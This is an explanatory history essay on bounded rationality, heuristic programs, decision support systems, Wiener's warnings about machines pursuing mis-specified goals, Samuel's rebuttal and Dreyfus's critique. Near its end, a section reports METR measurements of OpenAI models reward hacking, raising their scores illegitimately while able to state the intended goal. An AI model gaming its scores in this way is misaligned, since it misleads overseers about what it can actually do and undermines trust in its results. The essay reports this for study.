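Standard economic theory assumed a decision maker who knew every option, could work out what would follow from each, and picked the best. As a student in 1935, Simon looked at how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds and found that officials didn't decide this way. Those who maintained the grounds and those who supervised the children's activities disagreed about how to divide the money. In theory, they should have moved money from one to the other until an extra dollar did equal good in both. Nobody tried to work out that division, and Simon couldn't see how they could have.

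Simon developed an alternative, usually called bounded rationality, in *Administrative Behavior* and in papers of the 1950s. It holds that people decide sensibly within the limits of what they know, can calculate and have time to consider. Suppose a woman selling her house decides to accept any offer of at least $15,000, and to lower that figure if no offer reaches it after a few months. She turns down $13,000 and $14,500, then accepts $15,500, without learning whether the next buyer would have paid $17,000. Simon called this satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough.

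A satisficer needs only a way to produce options and a test for accepting one, and a programmer can write both. GPS works this way too. It stops at the first series of moves that reaches the goal, without checking whether a shorter one exists.

In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon complained that economists had left the study of how people actually decide mostly to sociologists, psychologists and political scientists. He named Edward Mason, Fritz Machlup and Milton Friedman among those who had placed such work outside economics.

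### The banquet speech

On 14 November 1957, Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He and Newell had written the speech together, and it appeared as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints much of it.

Simon told his audience that their methods worked on well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve with a known, practical procedure. He called every other problem ill structured. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy works with words rather than numbers, and someone judging a school system has no clear measure of success. For most practical problems, he said, no workable algorithm exists. Executives' most important decisions were mostly ill structured, so operations research had involved "the production-scheduling clerk" more than the board of directors.

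He then claimed that heuristic programs could let machines help with these problems too. His main evidence was the Logic Theorist. He also mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that played a fair game of checkers, and one that designed small electric motors from a customer's specifications. He warned that successful examples were still very few.

This evidence supports only part of the claim. Proving a theorem was ill structured in Simon's sense because no practical algorithm would find the proof, but the rules and the goal were clear. The same is true of checkers. None of his examples had a vague goal like the school system's, or needed a policy expressed in words. Heuristics had helped with problems too large to search completely, and he was extending that result to problems nobody had yet managed to state.

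Simon made four predictions for the next ten years.

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, which had been open since the 1930s. People had posed the question, so the date for "discover" is later and has no agreed answer |
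| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for Bach |
| Psychologists will express most of their theories as computer programs, or as descriptions in words of what such programs are like | Many psychologists adopted ideas from computing in the 1960s and 1970s, but most theories never took this form |

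All four predictions had failed by 1967. The chess prediction came true thirty years late, mainly because Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. Simon had expected programs to reach that level by searching selectively, as people do.

In October 1964, with three years to go, Simon still stood by the forecast, according to *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in *Fortune* magazine. By then no chess program played much better than an advanced novice. The best-known computer composition, the *Illiac Suite* from the University of Illinois, had impressed few people, and one of the milder comments was that repeated hearings tended to exasperate listeners. Simon also told Burck that he looked forward to computers solving countless problems too ill structured for people to solve.

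Richard Bellman, a RAND mathematician who had invented a method for planning decisions in stages, replied to the speech in a letter to the same journal, *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958). He wrote that anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet in his own time and country should follow a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions."

The joke's serious point is that a single machine can refute the claim that machines will never do something, while someone who says they will do it someday can always ask for more time. Simon had ended with a claim of the second kind, that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Bellman's principle is less fair to the four predictions, because Simon had given them a date. Anyone could check them in 1967 and see that he was wrong.

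### Routine decisions and the rest

Three years after the speech, Simon set out what he expected for managers in a short book, *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). He divided decision-making into three phases. In the intelligence phase, whose name he borrowed from the military, a manager looks for situations that call for a decision. In the design phase she works out possible actions, and in the choice phase she picks one. For example, a manager may notice that deliveries are late, consider adding a second supplier, holding more stock or writing a penalty into the contract, and then choose the second supplier.

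The phases rarely follow one another this neatly. To find out whether a second supplier is possible, the manager has to gather more information, which is intelligence work within the design phase. Simon called this "wheels within wheels". GPS's subgoals are similarly nested, each a small problem inside a larger one.

He also distinguished programmed from nonprogrammed decisions, which he saw as two ends of a continuum. A decision is programmed to the extent that it is routine and the organisation has a definite procedure for it. It is nonprogrammed if it is new, if its structure is hard to make out, or if it is important enough to deserve individual treatment. An organisation might therefore treat an important decision as nonprogrammed even if it could write a procedure for it.

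Simon matched each end of the continuum with older and newer techniques.

| | Older techniques | Newer techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed decisions | Habit, clerical routine, standard procedures | Operations research and electronic data processing |
| Nonprogrammed decisions | Judgement, intuition, rules of thumb, careful selection and training of executives | Heuristic problem solving, used to train people and to write programs |

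In 1960 the first row described work already under way, including Simon's own rule for the paint factory, but the new technique in the second row was still mostly a hope.

From this he forecast an organisation with three layers. The bottom layer would be a physical system that made and distributed goods. The middle layer would be the largely automatic programmed decisions that ran this system from day to day. The top layer would be people working with machines to make the nonprogrammed decisions, which included monitoring and redesigning the layers below. Managers would therefore spend less time on daily emergencies and more time designing the system that handled them.

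In his 1960 essay *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?*, Simon expected that well within 25 years machines would be technically capable of replacing people in every function in an organisation. He didn't think firms would actually replace everyone, because people would keep the jobs in which they had the greatest relative advantage. By 1985 computers did much of the routine work of large firms, such as payroll, billing and stock control, roughly as he had expected. But he had greatly overestimated what machines could do beyond that, since none could take over a manager's whole job.

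### What the Air Force was paying for

The US Air Force paid for much of the work on GPS through its contract with RAND. In the preface to his 1963 guide to the program, Newell gave a reason the Air Force might have had for funding it. He wrote that understanding how people solve problems, learn and adapt was worthwhile in itself, but was also "the essential basis" for improving "our large command and control systems", through which commanders receive information and direct their forces. The largest at the time was SAGE, a network of computers that combined radar reports from across North America and helped crews guide fighters towards approaching aircraft.

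Newell promised commanders less than Simon had promised managers. He gave no date and wrote only of the systems' "eventual effectiveness". He described GPS as a program for exploring how problem solving works, and there is no record of an air-defence crew using it. He also warned that his guide would be useful only to people with a deep technical interest in programming.

### A trust officer's portfolios

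The Carnegie group came closest to a high-level business decision with a program that chose shares. For *Portfolio Selection: A Simulation of Trust Investment* (1962), Geoffrey Clarkson studied a bank officer who invested money held in trust for clients. He interviewed the officer, reviewed records of past accounts, and had him think aloud, as Newell and Simon had done with students, while he chose investments.

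Clarkson's program followed the steps he had identified. It first used facts about the client, such as how much income she needed, to decide whether the account should aim for growth, income or a mixture. It then took industries that suited this aim and went through the bank's approved companies in each, applying yes-or-no tests on matters such as dividends and past growth. The program bought the first company that passed every test, worked out how many shares the account could afford, and moved on to another industry until the money ran out. It was satisficing in the way Simon described, because it never compared whole portfolios to find the best.

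He tested the program on four accounts from 1960. One was a growth account with $22,000 to invest.

| Company | Shares chosen by the program | Shares chosen by the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Dow Chemical | 50 | 50 |
| IBM | 10 | 10 |
| Merck | 60 | 60 |
| Owens-Corning Fiberglas | 45 | 50 |
| General American Transportation | 60 | none |
| Corning Glass | none | 30 |

Burck called the program's accuracy astonishing. It was impressive, but four accounts handled by one officer at one bank are a very small sample, and the officer was choosing from a list the bank had already narrowed. The test also measured only whether the program's choices matched the officer's, so if the officer chose badly, an accurate program would too. Clarkson had built the program to explain how the officer decided. A bank that wanted better investments would have needed a different test, such as comparing the returns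 on the program's and the officer's shares over several years.

Burck also wrote that Clarkson had used GPS, but Clarkson never mentions it in his own account. He did share Newell and Simon's way of studying people.

Other researchers used this method to model more routine work. NYU Stern's *Newell and Simon (1956) reintroduced introspection*, a set of teaching notes, lists a department-store manager, a material-control clerk and a production scheduler among the subjects. Richard Cyert, James March and C. G. Moore published the department-store model in 1963. On a sample of 197 invoices, it predicted the store's normal price to the penny 188 times. This test was much larger than Clarkson's, but the buyer was following a simple markup rule, so the decision was already close to the programmed end of Simon's continuum.

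### Balancing an assembly line

Fred Tonge of RAND tried the heuristic approach on the problem of assigning tasks to work stations on an assembly line. A product stops at each station for the same length of time, and some tasks have to come before others. The engineer wants to reach the required rate of production with as few stations as possible.

Suppose a factory needs one unit every 10 minutes. Task A takes 5 minutes, B takes 4, C, D and E take 3 each, and F takes 2 and can start only after A. The work adds up to 20 minutes, so two stations might be enough. A simple heuristic is to give each station the longest available task that still fits. The first station gets A and B, and the second gets C, D and E. Each then has 9 minutes of work, so F fits in neither and the factory needs a third station. But two stations are enough if the first does A, C and F and the second does B, D and E,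 because each then has exactly 10 minutes of work.

With six tasks, anybody can find the better arrangement by trial and error, but a real line may have dozens, which allow far too many arrangements to check. In *A Heuristic Program for Assembly Line Balancing*, Tonge (1960) aimed for an acceptable answer that might not be the best. *Summary of a Heuristic Line Balancing Procedure* describes his program's three phases. The program first grouped neighbouring tasks into larger ones to make the problem smaller. It then assigned these groups to stations, breaking up a group only if it could not place it whole. Finally, it moved tasks between stations to spread the work as evenly as possible.

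A line can spread the work evenly and still have more stations than it needs. The three-station line above could instead have stations with 7, 7 and 6 minutes of work, which is fairer to the workers but still uses one station too many. Tonge ran his program on real industrial problems and concluded that the approach was useful for complex management problems.

He took his program's techniques from the Logic Theorist and the group's chess program, but wrote it specifically for assembly lines. A general program, though again not GPS, did eventually balance them. *Assembly Line Balancing using Best Bud Search* (1972) describes this program, which had previously answered questions and proved theorems, and reports that it was quite effective.

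GPS never became a working aid for managers. Neither its 1963 tasks nor its eleven 1969 tasks included a business or military decision. It influenced management through people who had worked with its authors or read their work, and then wrote separate programs for particular banks or factories.

### A computer to think with

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who worked on computers at Bolt Beranek and Newman in Massachusetts, expected people and machines to share the work for some time. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he described an informal study of how he spent his working hours. About 85 per cent of the time he counted as thinking went on getting ready to think. He spent hours collecting figures, converting them to the same units and plotting graphs, then needed only seconds to see what a graph meant. He also noticed that he chose what to work on partly by how much clerical work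 it would take.

Licklider wanted the computer to do this preparation while he was thinking. People would set the goals, suggest hypotheses and judge the results, and the machine would calculate, look things up and show what followed from an assumption. This required a computer that answered at once. At the time, users normally handed a problem to a programmer and came back later for a printout. He asked readers to imagine a commander directing a battle this way, who would state his problem today, see a programmer tomorrow and receive twenty feet of numbers the following week, long after the battle was over.

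Licklider didn't claim that people would always be needed. He cited an Air Force estimate that machines would not do much militarily important thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. He and Simon both expected machines to become very capable, but they differed over what to build first. Licklider's proposal did not require anyone to have worked out how people think.

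According to DSSResources, a website on the history of the field, interactive computers became available during the 1960s, partly through MIT's Project MAC, whose architect was Licklider. In 1966 and 1967 Michael Scott Morton, a doctoral student at Harvard Business School, tested interactive computing on managers. DSSResources' *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems* describes how marketing and production managers at a maker of laundry equipment planned production together using a screen and a light pen, connected by modem to a pair of large computers. Scott Morton later recalled in *Reflections of Decision Support Pioneers* that for the right class of decisions such systems could greatly improve both the decisions and the way managers reached them. His judgement is based on one group of managers using a system he built himself.

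### Simon's categories put to another use

By 1971 large firms had been installing computers for some fifteen years. Gorry and Scott Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, argued that these computers had done very little to change how managers made decisions. Most were used for routine processing. They kept Simon's distinction between programmed and nonprogrammed decisions but renamed its two ends "structured" and "unstructured", because "programmed" put too much emphasis on the computer. They combined it with three levels of management activity defined by Robert Anthony, a professor at Harvard Business School.

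| | Carrying out specific tasks | Managing people and resources | Setting the organisation's aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | Processing orders, reordering stock | Analysing budget variances, short-term forecasting | Choosing a mix of oil tankers, locating a factory |
| Unstructured | Scheduling jobs on machines | Preparing budgets, planning sales and production | Mergers, new products |

Some decisions made by senior managers are more structured than decisions made below them. Senior managers choose where to locate a factory, but they can largely settle the question with a model, while scheduling jobs in a workshop still took judgement. Gorry and Scott Morton also classed sales and production planning as unstructured, sixteen years after Simon and his colleagues had published a formula for production planning.

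They then used Simon's three phases to decide what the computer should do. If intelligence, design and choice are all structured, the computer can make the whole decision. If only one or two are, the computer can do those and the manager does the rest. They called these decisions semi-structured and thought interactive terminals would help most with them. If no phase is structured, the computer can only supply data and display it clearly.

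They doubted that managers needed much more information. Most managers already had more than they could use, and made sense of it with very simple models, such as assuming that next year would resemble last year. A designer could help more by working with a manager to spell out the model in his head and then improving it. This takes different skills from automating a stockroom, where the goal is clear and a textbook formula often exists.

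Reordering stock had once been skilled work for a well-paid middle manager. By 1971 many firms used a formula for the economic order quantity, which balances the cost of placing orders against the cost of holding stock:

order quantity = √(2 × yearly sales × cost of placing an order ÷ yearly cost of holding one item)

Suppose the shopkeeper sells 5,000 light bulbs a year, each order costs her $5 to place, and a bulb costs 20 cents a year to store. The formula gives an order size of √(2 × 5,000 × 5 ÷ 0.20) = 500 bulbs. Ten orders a year cost $50, and storing an average stock of 250 bulbs costs another $50. If she ordered 100 bulbs fifty times a year instead, she would pay $250 for the orders and $10 for storage.

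In a draft of February 1971, Gorry and Scott Morton called systems for the unstructured half of their table "management decision systems". DSSResources credits their article, published that autumn, with the first use of "decision support system". Scott Morton also used the term in the title of a 1973 paper, *Decision support systems*, so *Historical Overview of Decision Support Systems (DSS)* dates it too late when it credits Peter Keen in the late 1970s. In 1978, Keen and Scott Morton gave the term an influential definition, which required that the manager's judgement be essential to the decision.

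*Decision Support Systems or Whatever Happened to M.I.S.?* (1982) dismissed the new term "decision support systems" as a redundant name for part of management science, with no formal theory behind it, and predicted that very few chief executives would choose to become programmers. The complaint about novelty is partly fair, because Morse and Kimball had already insisted that analysts should inform an executive's decision and not make it. But a manager could now query the model himself and get an answer while he was still thinking about the problem.

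Gorry and Scott Morton expected the boundary between structured and unstructured decisions to move. To support a manager, an analyst has to describe how the manager decides, and any part of the description that is exact enough can become a program. They acknowledged that building support systems would therefore speed up automation. They thought managers had nothing to fear from this, because the supply of problems was infinite, with ten more for every one solved. But an endless supply of problems keeps managers employed only if they remain better than machines at some of them, or if firms leave some to people anyway.

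## Wiener's warning about machines that pursue the wrong purpose

While Simon was forecasting machines that could do any job in a company, Wiener was worrying about the goals such machines would pursue. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that people might give a machine a goal they did not really want and find out too late to stop it. The paper is a version of a lecture he gave in Chicago on 27 December 1959, at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association's journal, *Science*, published it the following May.

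Wiener entirely rejected a belief that he thought most of the public held. In this view, people will always be able to control the machines they build, because a machine can produce only what someone put into it. His argument has four steps.

1. A machine that learns can find strategies its makers did not foresee.
2. It can act faster than people can understand what it is doing.
3. To stop it in time, people need to know that it is going wrong, as well as having a switch.
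4. Since they may not know in time, the purpose they give it at the start must be the one they really want.

### A checkers program that beat its author

Wiener's evidence that machines could develop unforeseen strategies was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that by 1952 Samuel had a version that could play against a person. A later version learned from its games.

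In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener describes how a program of this kind chooses a move. It scores the position each legal move would lead to by adding up weighted features such as command of the board, mobility and number of pieces. Wiener gives 10, 3 and 2 as one possible set of weights for these three features, and 9, 4 and 4 as another. Suppose the program must choose between two moves with the following invented values.

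| | Move X | Move Y |
|---|---|---|
| Command, mobility, pieces | 3, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Score with weights 10, 3, 2 | 33 | 30 |
| Score with weights 9, 4, 4 | 31 | 34 |

A program with fixed weights of 10, 3 and 2 will always choose X, so an opponent who finds a way to beat it can use the same trick every time. A learning program periodically reviews its finished games and adjusts the weights to give higher scores to the kinds of position that led to wins. If the weights become 9, 4 and 4, it will switch to Y without anyone programming that change.

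Wiener wrote in a 1960 article that after 10 to 20 hours of play, checkers programs became markedly better than their programmers. He concluded that they "most definitely escape" from their makers' completely effective control. This was an overstatement. Samuel, who wrote one such program, said he was no checkers expert, and Wiener reported in 1964 that Samuel had beaten the program again after a little instruction and practice. Samuel could also turn it off whenever he liked. The program could consider only a limited set of features, and it finished off opponents clumsily because it used the same strategy at the end of a game as in the middle.

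The case supports a narrower claim, that Samuel knew exactly how his program chose its moves but could not predict them, and this is enough for the argument. Wiener pointed out that if Samuel had foreseen all the program's new habits, he would have had no difficulty winning.

### Too fast to understand

Wiener conceded that people could probably understand any machine they built eventually. But he argued that if they understood it only after it had finished its task, they would be too late to control it. He compared this to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit a wall.

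A switch does not solve the problem, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient has the strength to stand but can't, because he gets no signals from his muscles about his position. The owner of a fast machine may likewise be able to stop it but have no sign that he should. Wiener's other example was the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and doesn't know the spell that stops it. If the boy had searched his master's books for the spell, he might have drowned before he found it.

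Wiener therefore concluded that people who start a machine they can't effectively interrupt had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

The condition about interruption matters because people can often catch a bad objective before it does harm. Dantzig was not harmed by the menu with 500 gallons of vinegar because he read it before eating anything. Wiener's warning applies most strongly to machines that act, and to recommendations that people follow without checking.

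Wiener thought the trouble could arise whenever two controllers worked together at very different speeds, not only when a machine was the faster one. His example was science, in which 50 years are like a day in one person's life. A researcher sees only a small part of the process, so she can't assume her results will serve the ends she cares about.

### A war won on points

Wiener thought governments might well use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to decide what counted as winning.

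Suppose the designers award 10 points for each enemy base destroyed and subtract 1 point for each of their own cities lost. A plan that destroys eight bases and loses 30 cities scores 80 − 30 = 50. A plan that avoids war scores zero. The machine will choose the first plan, which is the correct play under these rules. Wiener called this a nominal victory on points that sacrificed everything the country cared about, even its survival.

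The designers could make the penalty for losing a city much larger, but they would be guessing how large it should be. Wiener pointed out in 1964 that nobody had experienced a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, and that armies' war games had always lagged behind the facts. He had little evidence that anyone planned to hand over the decision, and wrote only that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States and Russia were toying with the idea.

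His third case was slavery. A slaveholder wants a slave who is intelligent enough to be useful but also obedient, and Wiener thought that complete intelligence and complete obedience could not go together. He imagined a clever Greek philosopher who was enslaved by a less intelligent Roman and ended up running his master's affairs. He expected the same to happen with machines as they became more capable.

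The enslaved philosopher is the weakest of Wiener's examples. He dominates his master because he has wishes of his own, and Wiener gave no reason to think a checkers program had any. The war game example doesn't require the machine to have wishes, because a machine can lose 30 cities while doing exactly what its designers told it to do.

### The bottle factory

Wiener's most ordinary example is a man who programs his bottle factory for maximum productivity. He goes bankrupt because, by the time he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier, he has made an enormous stock of bottles he can't sell.

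Suppose the factory can make up to 1,000,000 bottles a month. Each bottle costs 6 cents in materials and wages and sells for 10 cents. Rent and other fixed costs come to $20,000 a month, and the owner has $100,000 in the bank. At first, customers want every bottle he can make. A program that maximises output and a program that maximises profit would both make 1,000,000 bottles a month. Either way he earns $100,000 − $60,000 − $20,000 = $20,000 a month, so he can't tell from the results which program he has bought.

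Then some of his customers switch to cans, and orders fall to 600,000 a month. The profit-maximising program cuts production to match. Monthly profit falls to $60,000 − $36,000 − $20,000 = $4,000, but the factory survives. The other program keeps making 1,000,000 bottles, so the owner takes in $60,000 a month and spends $80,000.

| Months after orders fall | Cash, maximising profit | Cash, maximising output | Unsold bottles, maximising output |
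|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 0 |
| 1 | $104,000 | $80,000 | 400,000 |
| 2 | $108,000 | $60,000 | 800,000 |
| 3 | $112,000 | $40,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 4 | $116,000 | $20,000 | 1,600,000 |
| 5 | $120,000 | $0 | 2,000,000 |
| 6 | $124,000 | −$20,000 | 2,400,000 |

An owner who watched his bank balance would notice within weeks, but one who relied on his profit figures might not. If his accountant values unsold bottles at the 6 cents each they cost to make, the extra 400,000 bottles count as $24,000 of new assets every month. That turns a $20,000 fall in cash into a reported profit of $4,000, the same as the well-programmed factory earns. He finds out when he tries to sell the stock or can't pay his suppliers.

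The wrong objective ruins the factory owner only if he takes too long to notice it. If he catches the mistake after one month, he has $80,000 and 400,000 spare bottles. The next month he makes only 200,000, sells 600,000 and ends with $108,000, the same as if he had maximised profit all along (ignoring the cost of storage). If he notices only after six months, he has already run out of money. A bank might lend him enough to survive until he sold the bottles if people still wanted them, but in Wiener's example they are unsalable.

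This differs from the ship that swung further and further off course, where the objective was right but the helmsman corrected late because he had old information. The bottle factory's own feedback can work perfectly. If a machine jams and output drops, the program detects the drop at once and restores production. But only the owner checks whether the output is still what he wants, and his feedback is slow.

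Profit is a better objective than output here, but it could go wrong in the same way. A program that maximised profit might save money by skipping maintenance or dumping waste into a river, and the owner's accounts would show high profits until a machine broke down or the neighbours sued.

### The monkey's paw and the emergency handle

Wiener had been working towards this argument for more than ten years. In an essay he drafted for the *New York Times* in 1949, which the paper didn't print at the time, he warned that machines would do what people asked, not what people "ought to ask them to do". Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces part of the essay. Wiener ended it by saying that people could be humble and live well with the help of machines, or be arrogant and die.

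The 1950 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* was more about people who misuse machines. In an introduction to the book, the historian Steve Heims quotes Wiener's promise in that edition to protest against the "inhuman use of human beings" and his warning about selfish exploitation of machines. Wiener's reply to Dubarle reflects the same concern, since he feared Dubarle's governing machine mainly as a tool for one group to control another. Heims finds the revised 1954 edition more philosophical and less political.

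In that revised edition, Wiener compared two kinds of dangerous decision-making machine to magical things in stories. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father uses a magic paw to wish for money, which arrives as compensation from the factory where his son has just died in an accident. Wiener wrote that a machine that can't learn is like the paw because it takes its instructions literally. A machine that learns is more like the djinnee that a fisherman in the *Arabian Nights* lets out of a bottle, because nothing obliges it to make the decisions its owner would have made. Wiener extended the warning to armies, corporations and government bureaus, which could also give disastrous answers if people asked them the wrong questions.

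By 1964 Wiener had combined the two stories. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he expected learning machines to be as literal-minded as the monkey's paw. Learning gives such a machine more ways to reach its goal but doesn't change the goal its programmer wrote. This argument is better than the earlier ones because it requires neither a tyrant who misuses the machine nor a machine with plans of its own. An honest owner with a well-built machine can still get a terrible result.

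In the 1964 book, Wiener also observed that people usually get what they want by stages, comparing each result with what they expected so they can turn back if something is wrong. The risk grows when a machine does all the checking itself and nobody can inspect it until it has finished. He said he would hate to ride in the first car with automatic steering unless it had a handle he could use to take over if it was heading for a tree.

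Wiener had less faith in "failsafe" devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, because they are of little use against a danger nobody has recognised. An engineer can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding when it fails, because she already knows that it might explode.

For tasks whose success is hard to define, Wiener wanted a person to stay involved as a critic. His example was machine translation. One could test an English-to-Danish program by having another program translate its output back into English and checking whether the meaning was preserved. Wiener considered this test necessary but not sufficient. If both programs wrongly paired the English word for "sister" with the Danish word for "brother", a text about a sister would come back intact, but the Danish version would mislead every reader. He thought an expert linguist should correct the machine as a schoolteacher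 corrects pupils, at least until it had learned enough.

This advice is easier to follow than Wiener's advice of 1960, because nobody can be quite sure of having stated a purpose correctly. Wiener wrote that designers of a fully automatic system would have to foresee every step. If people can intervene while the machine is running, they can recover from a mistake. But this works only if the operator can see the danger, so the operator still needs information, a need Wiener had explained with the case of ataxia.

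Wiener also thought some people wanted machines to decide so that they could avoid blame. He compared them to a firing squad in which some rifles hold blanks, so that no soldier has to believe he fired a fatal shot. In a 1964 interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, U.S. News & World Report asked him whether computers might one day get the upper hand. He said there was definitely a danger, and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness".

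### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He had written the program Wiener relied on and thought Wiener had misunderstood what it showed. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*).

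Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have come from a person. The programmer specifies some in advance, and the machine derives the others, its subsidiary intentions, from these by rules the programmer also specified. In checkers, for instance, the programmer tells the machine to win, so the machine tries to control the centre of the board. Even a program that rewrote its own rules would first need instructions for how to do it. Samuel argued that anyone who disagreed had to believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

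Samuel did not dispute Wiener's advice to put the right purpose into a machine, but he thought it was obvious. He compared it to setting a thermostat. Someone who wants the house at 70 degrees in the morning can set the dial to 70 and go to sleep without worrying that the furnace will switch itself to 32. Samuel also rejected the comparison with slavery, arguing that a human slave has needs and a will, and that a machine does not acquire them by imitating some human behaviour.

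Newspapers picked up the dispute, and one ran a headline saying that IBM experts denied "electronic brains" threatened to take over the world. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and said that people ought in justice to hand its tasks over to machines.

Samuel had not changed his mind by 1981. The mathematician Pesi Masani, who edited Wiener's collected works, sent him material including a paper from the early 1950s in which Wiener was still fairly relaxed about computers. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, praised that paper as level-headed and complained that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He called it an irony of fate that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers had done a great deal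 of good.

In a covering letter to Masani, Samuel admitted that he had found it very difficult to write a satisfactory review while disagreeing with Wiener so much. He also drafted a sentence saying that recent progress in microchips would have made Wiener worry even more, but left it out of the final comments.

### A warning that needs no will

Samuel was right that the machines of his day, including his own program, had no will. Wiener's talk of slaves, djinnees and escape from control gave readers good reason to think he was claiming that they did, but his main argument does not depend on it. Samuel would recognise every intention in the bottle factory example. The owner specified maximum output, and the program derived everything else from that, including its orders for more materials. The owner went bankrupt even though the program added no goal of its own.

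Samuel's slogan is true if it means that everything a machine does follows from its program and the data it receives, but his losses to his own checkers program refute it if it means that the programmer must already have known what the machine would do. Wiener made this distinction in *God and Golem, Inc.* He agreed that the designer had in one sense built in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence, but added that the designer need not have foreseen the habits that resulted.

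Wiener and Samuel mainly disagreed about how hard it is to choose a purpose. Choosing one for a thermostat is easy, because the number on the dial is very nearly what the owner wants, and he will feel cold if he gets it wrong. The bottle manufacturer also got the high output he wanted, and output was a good stand-in for profit as long as customers bought everything he made. When orders fell, high output was no longer profitable, but by then he had stopped paying attention. Samuel's example leaves out the roughly right goal and the long wait before the error showed, which together ruined the manufacturer.

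Samuel's 1981 verdict is hard to assess as evidence. Wiener's warning applied only to machines that learn, act quickly on important matters and are difficult to interrupt. By Samuel's own account, computers had turned out to be used mainly for storing and processing information, and the automatic factory was still not fully realised. Twenty years without a disaster mostly showed that few people had yet built the kind of machine Wiener had in mind.

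Wiener and Samuel may have agreed more than either realised. In the paper that Samuel admired, Wiener had written that the dangers of machines were merely those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel called this conclusion "still valid" in one of his drafts, and he objected to people who blamed the computer for human failings. In his 1960 argument, Wiener also blamed the people who chose the wrong goal, and added that a fast machine gives them less time to notice.

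### The goal as scored and the goal as intended

AI researchers who study how to make machines pursue the goals people intend now treat Wiener's article as an early statement of their problem. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, quotes its warning about purpose in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, opens with the same warning and proposes that a machine should start out uncertain about what a person wants and learn it partly by watching that person. Russell argues that such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence that it has misjudged the goal. This approach relaxes Wiener's demand that people get the purpose right before they start, although the machine still has to draw the right conclusions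 from what it sees.

Researchers can now measure how often AI systems meet the goal as scored but not as intended. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had tried to raise its score illegitimately in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. In June 2026 METR estimated the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust, but with a gap that large, anyone who looked only at the scores would have badly misjudged what the model could do. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the user had intended this kind of behaviour, it answered no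 every time. Unlike Wiener's literal-minded genie, the model could state the intended goal correctly and still pursue the score, so a clearer statement of the purpose might not have been enough.

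## Whether human judgement can be written as rules

Wiener expected machines to become good at reaching goals and worried about which goals people would give them. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, doubted that machines would become that capable. In 1964 the RAND Corporation hired him as a consultant to assess Newell and Simon's research. Brey (2001) traces the invitation to Dreyfus's brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND.

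Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, described the same pattern in game playing, problem solving and machine translation: quick success on simple cases, followed by very little progress. American agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, and researchers had mostly learned how hard it was. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who had written a geometry program, forecast that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they were not. Researchers saw such failures as delays, while Dreyfus thought they were close to a limit, because people understand things in ways that no set of explicit instructions captures.

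### Noticing the rook

Dreyfus took one of his main examples from a chess player whom Newell and Simon had recorded thinking aloud. The player notices that one of his opponent's rooks has no defender, then works out that if he pushes a pawn and the bishop retreats, he can give check with his queen and take the rook. Dreyfus called this calculation "counting out" and agreed that computers could do it. He called noticing the undefended rook "zeroing in" and argued that it was a different kind of thinking.

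Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a player considers fewer than 100 positions when analysing a move. Dreyfus thought this far too few for the player to have found the rook by going through the pieces and their possible defenders. He also questioned whether the player searches unconsciously. If that search is so fast and accurate, he asked, why does the player switch to slow conscious counting as soon as he spots the rook? And if it is inaccurate, what would he gain by doing the same thing again consciously? Dreyfus argued instead that cues from all over the board affect how each part of it looks, without the player considering them one by one. In the same way, the front of a familiar house looks like more than a façade to someone who knows the rooms behind it.

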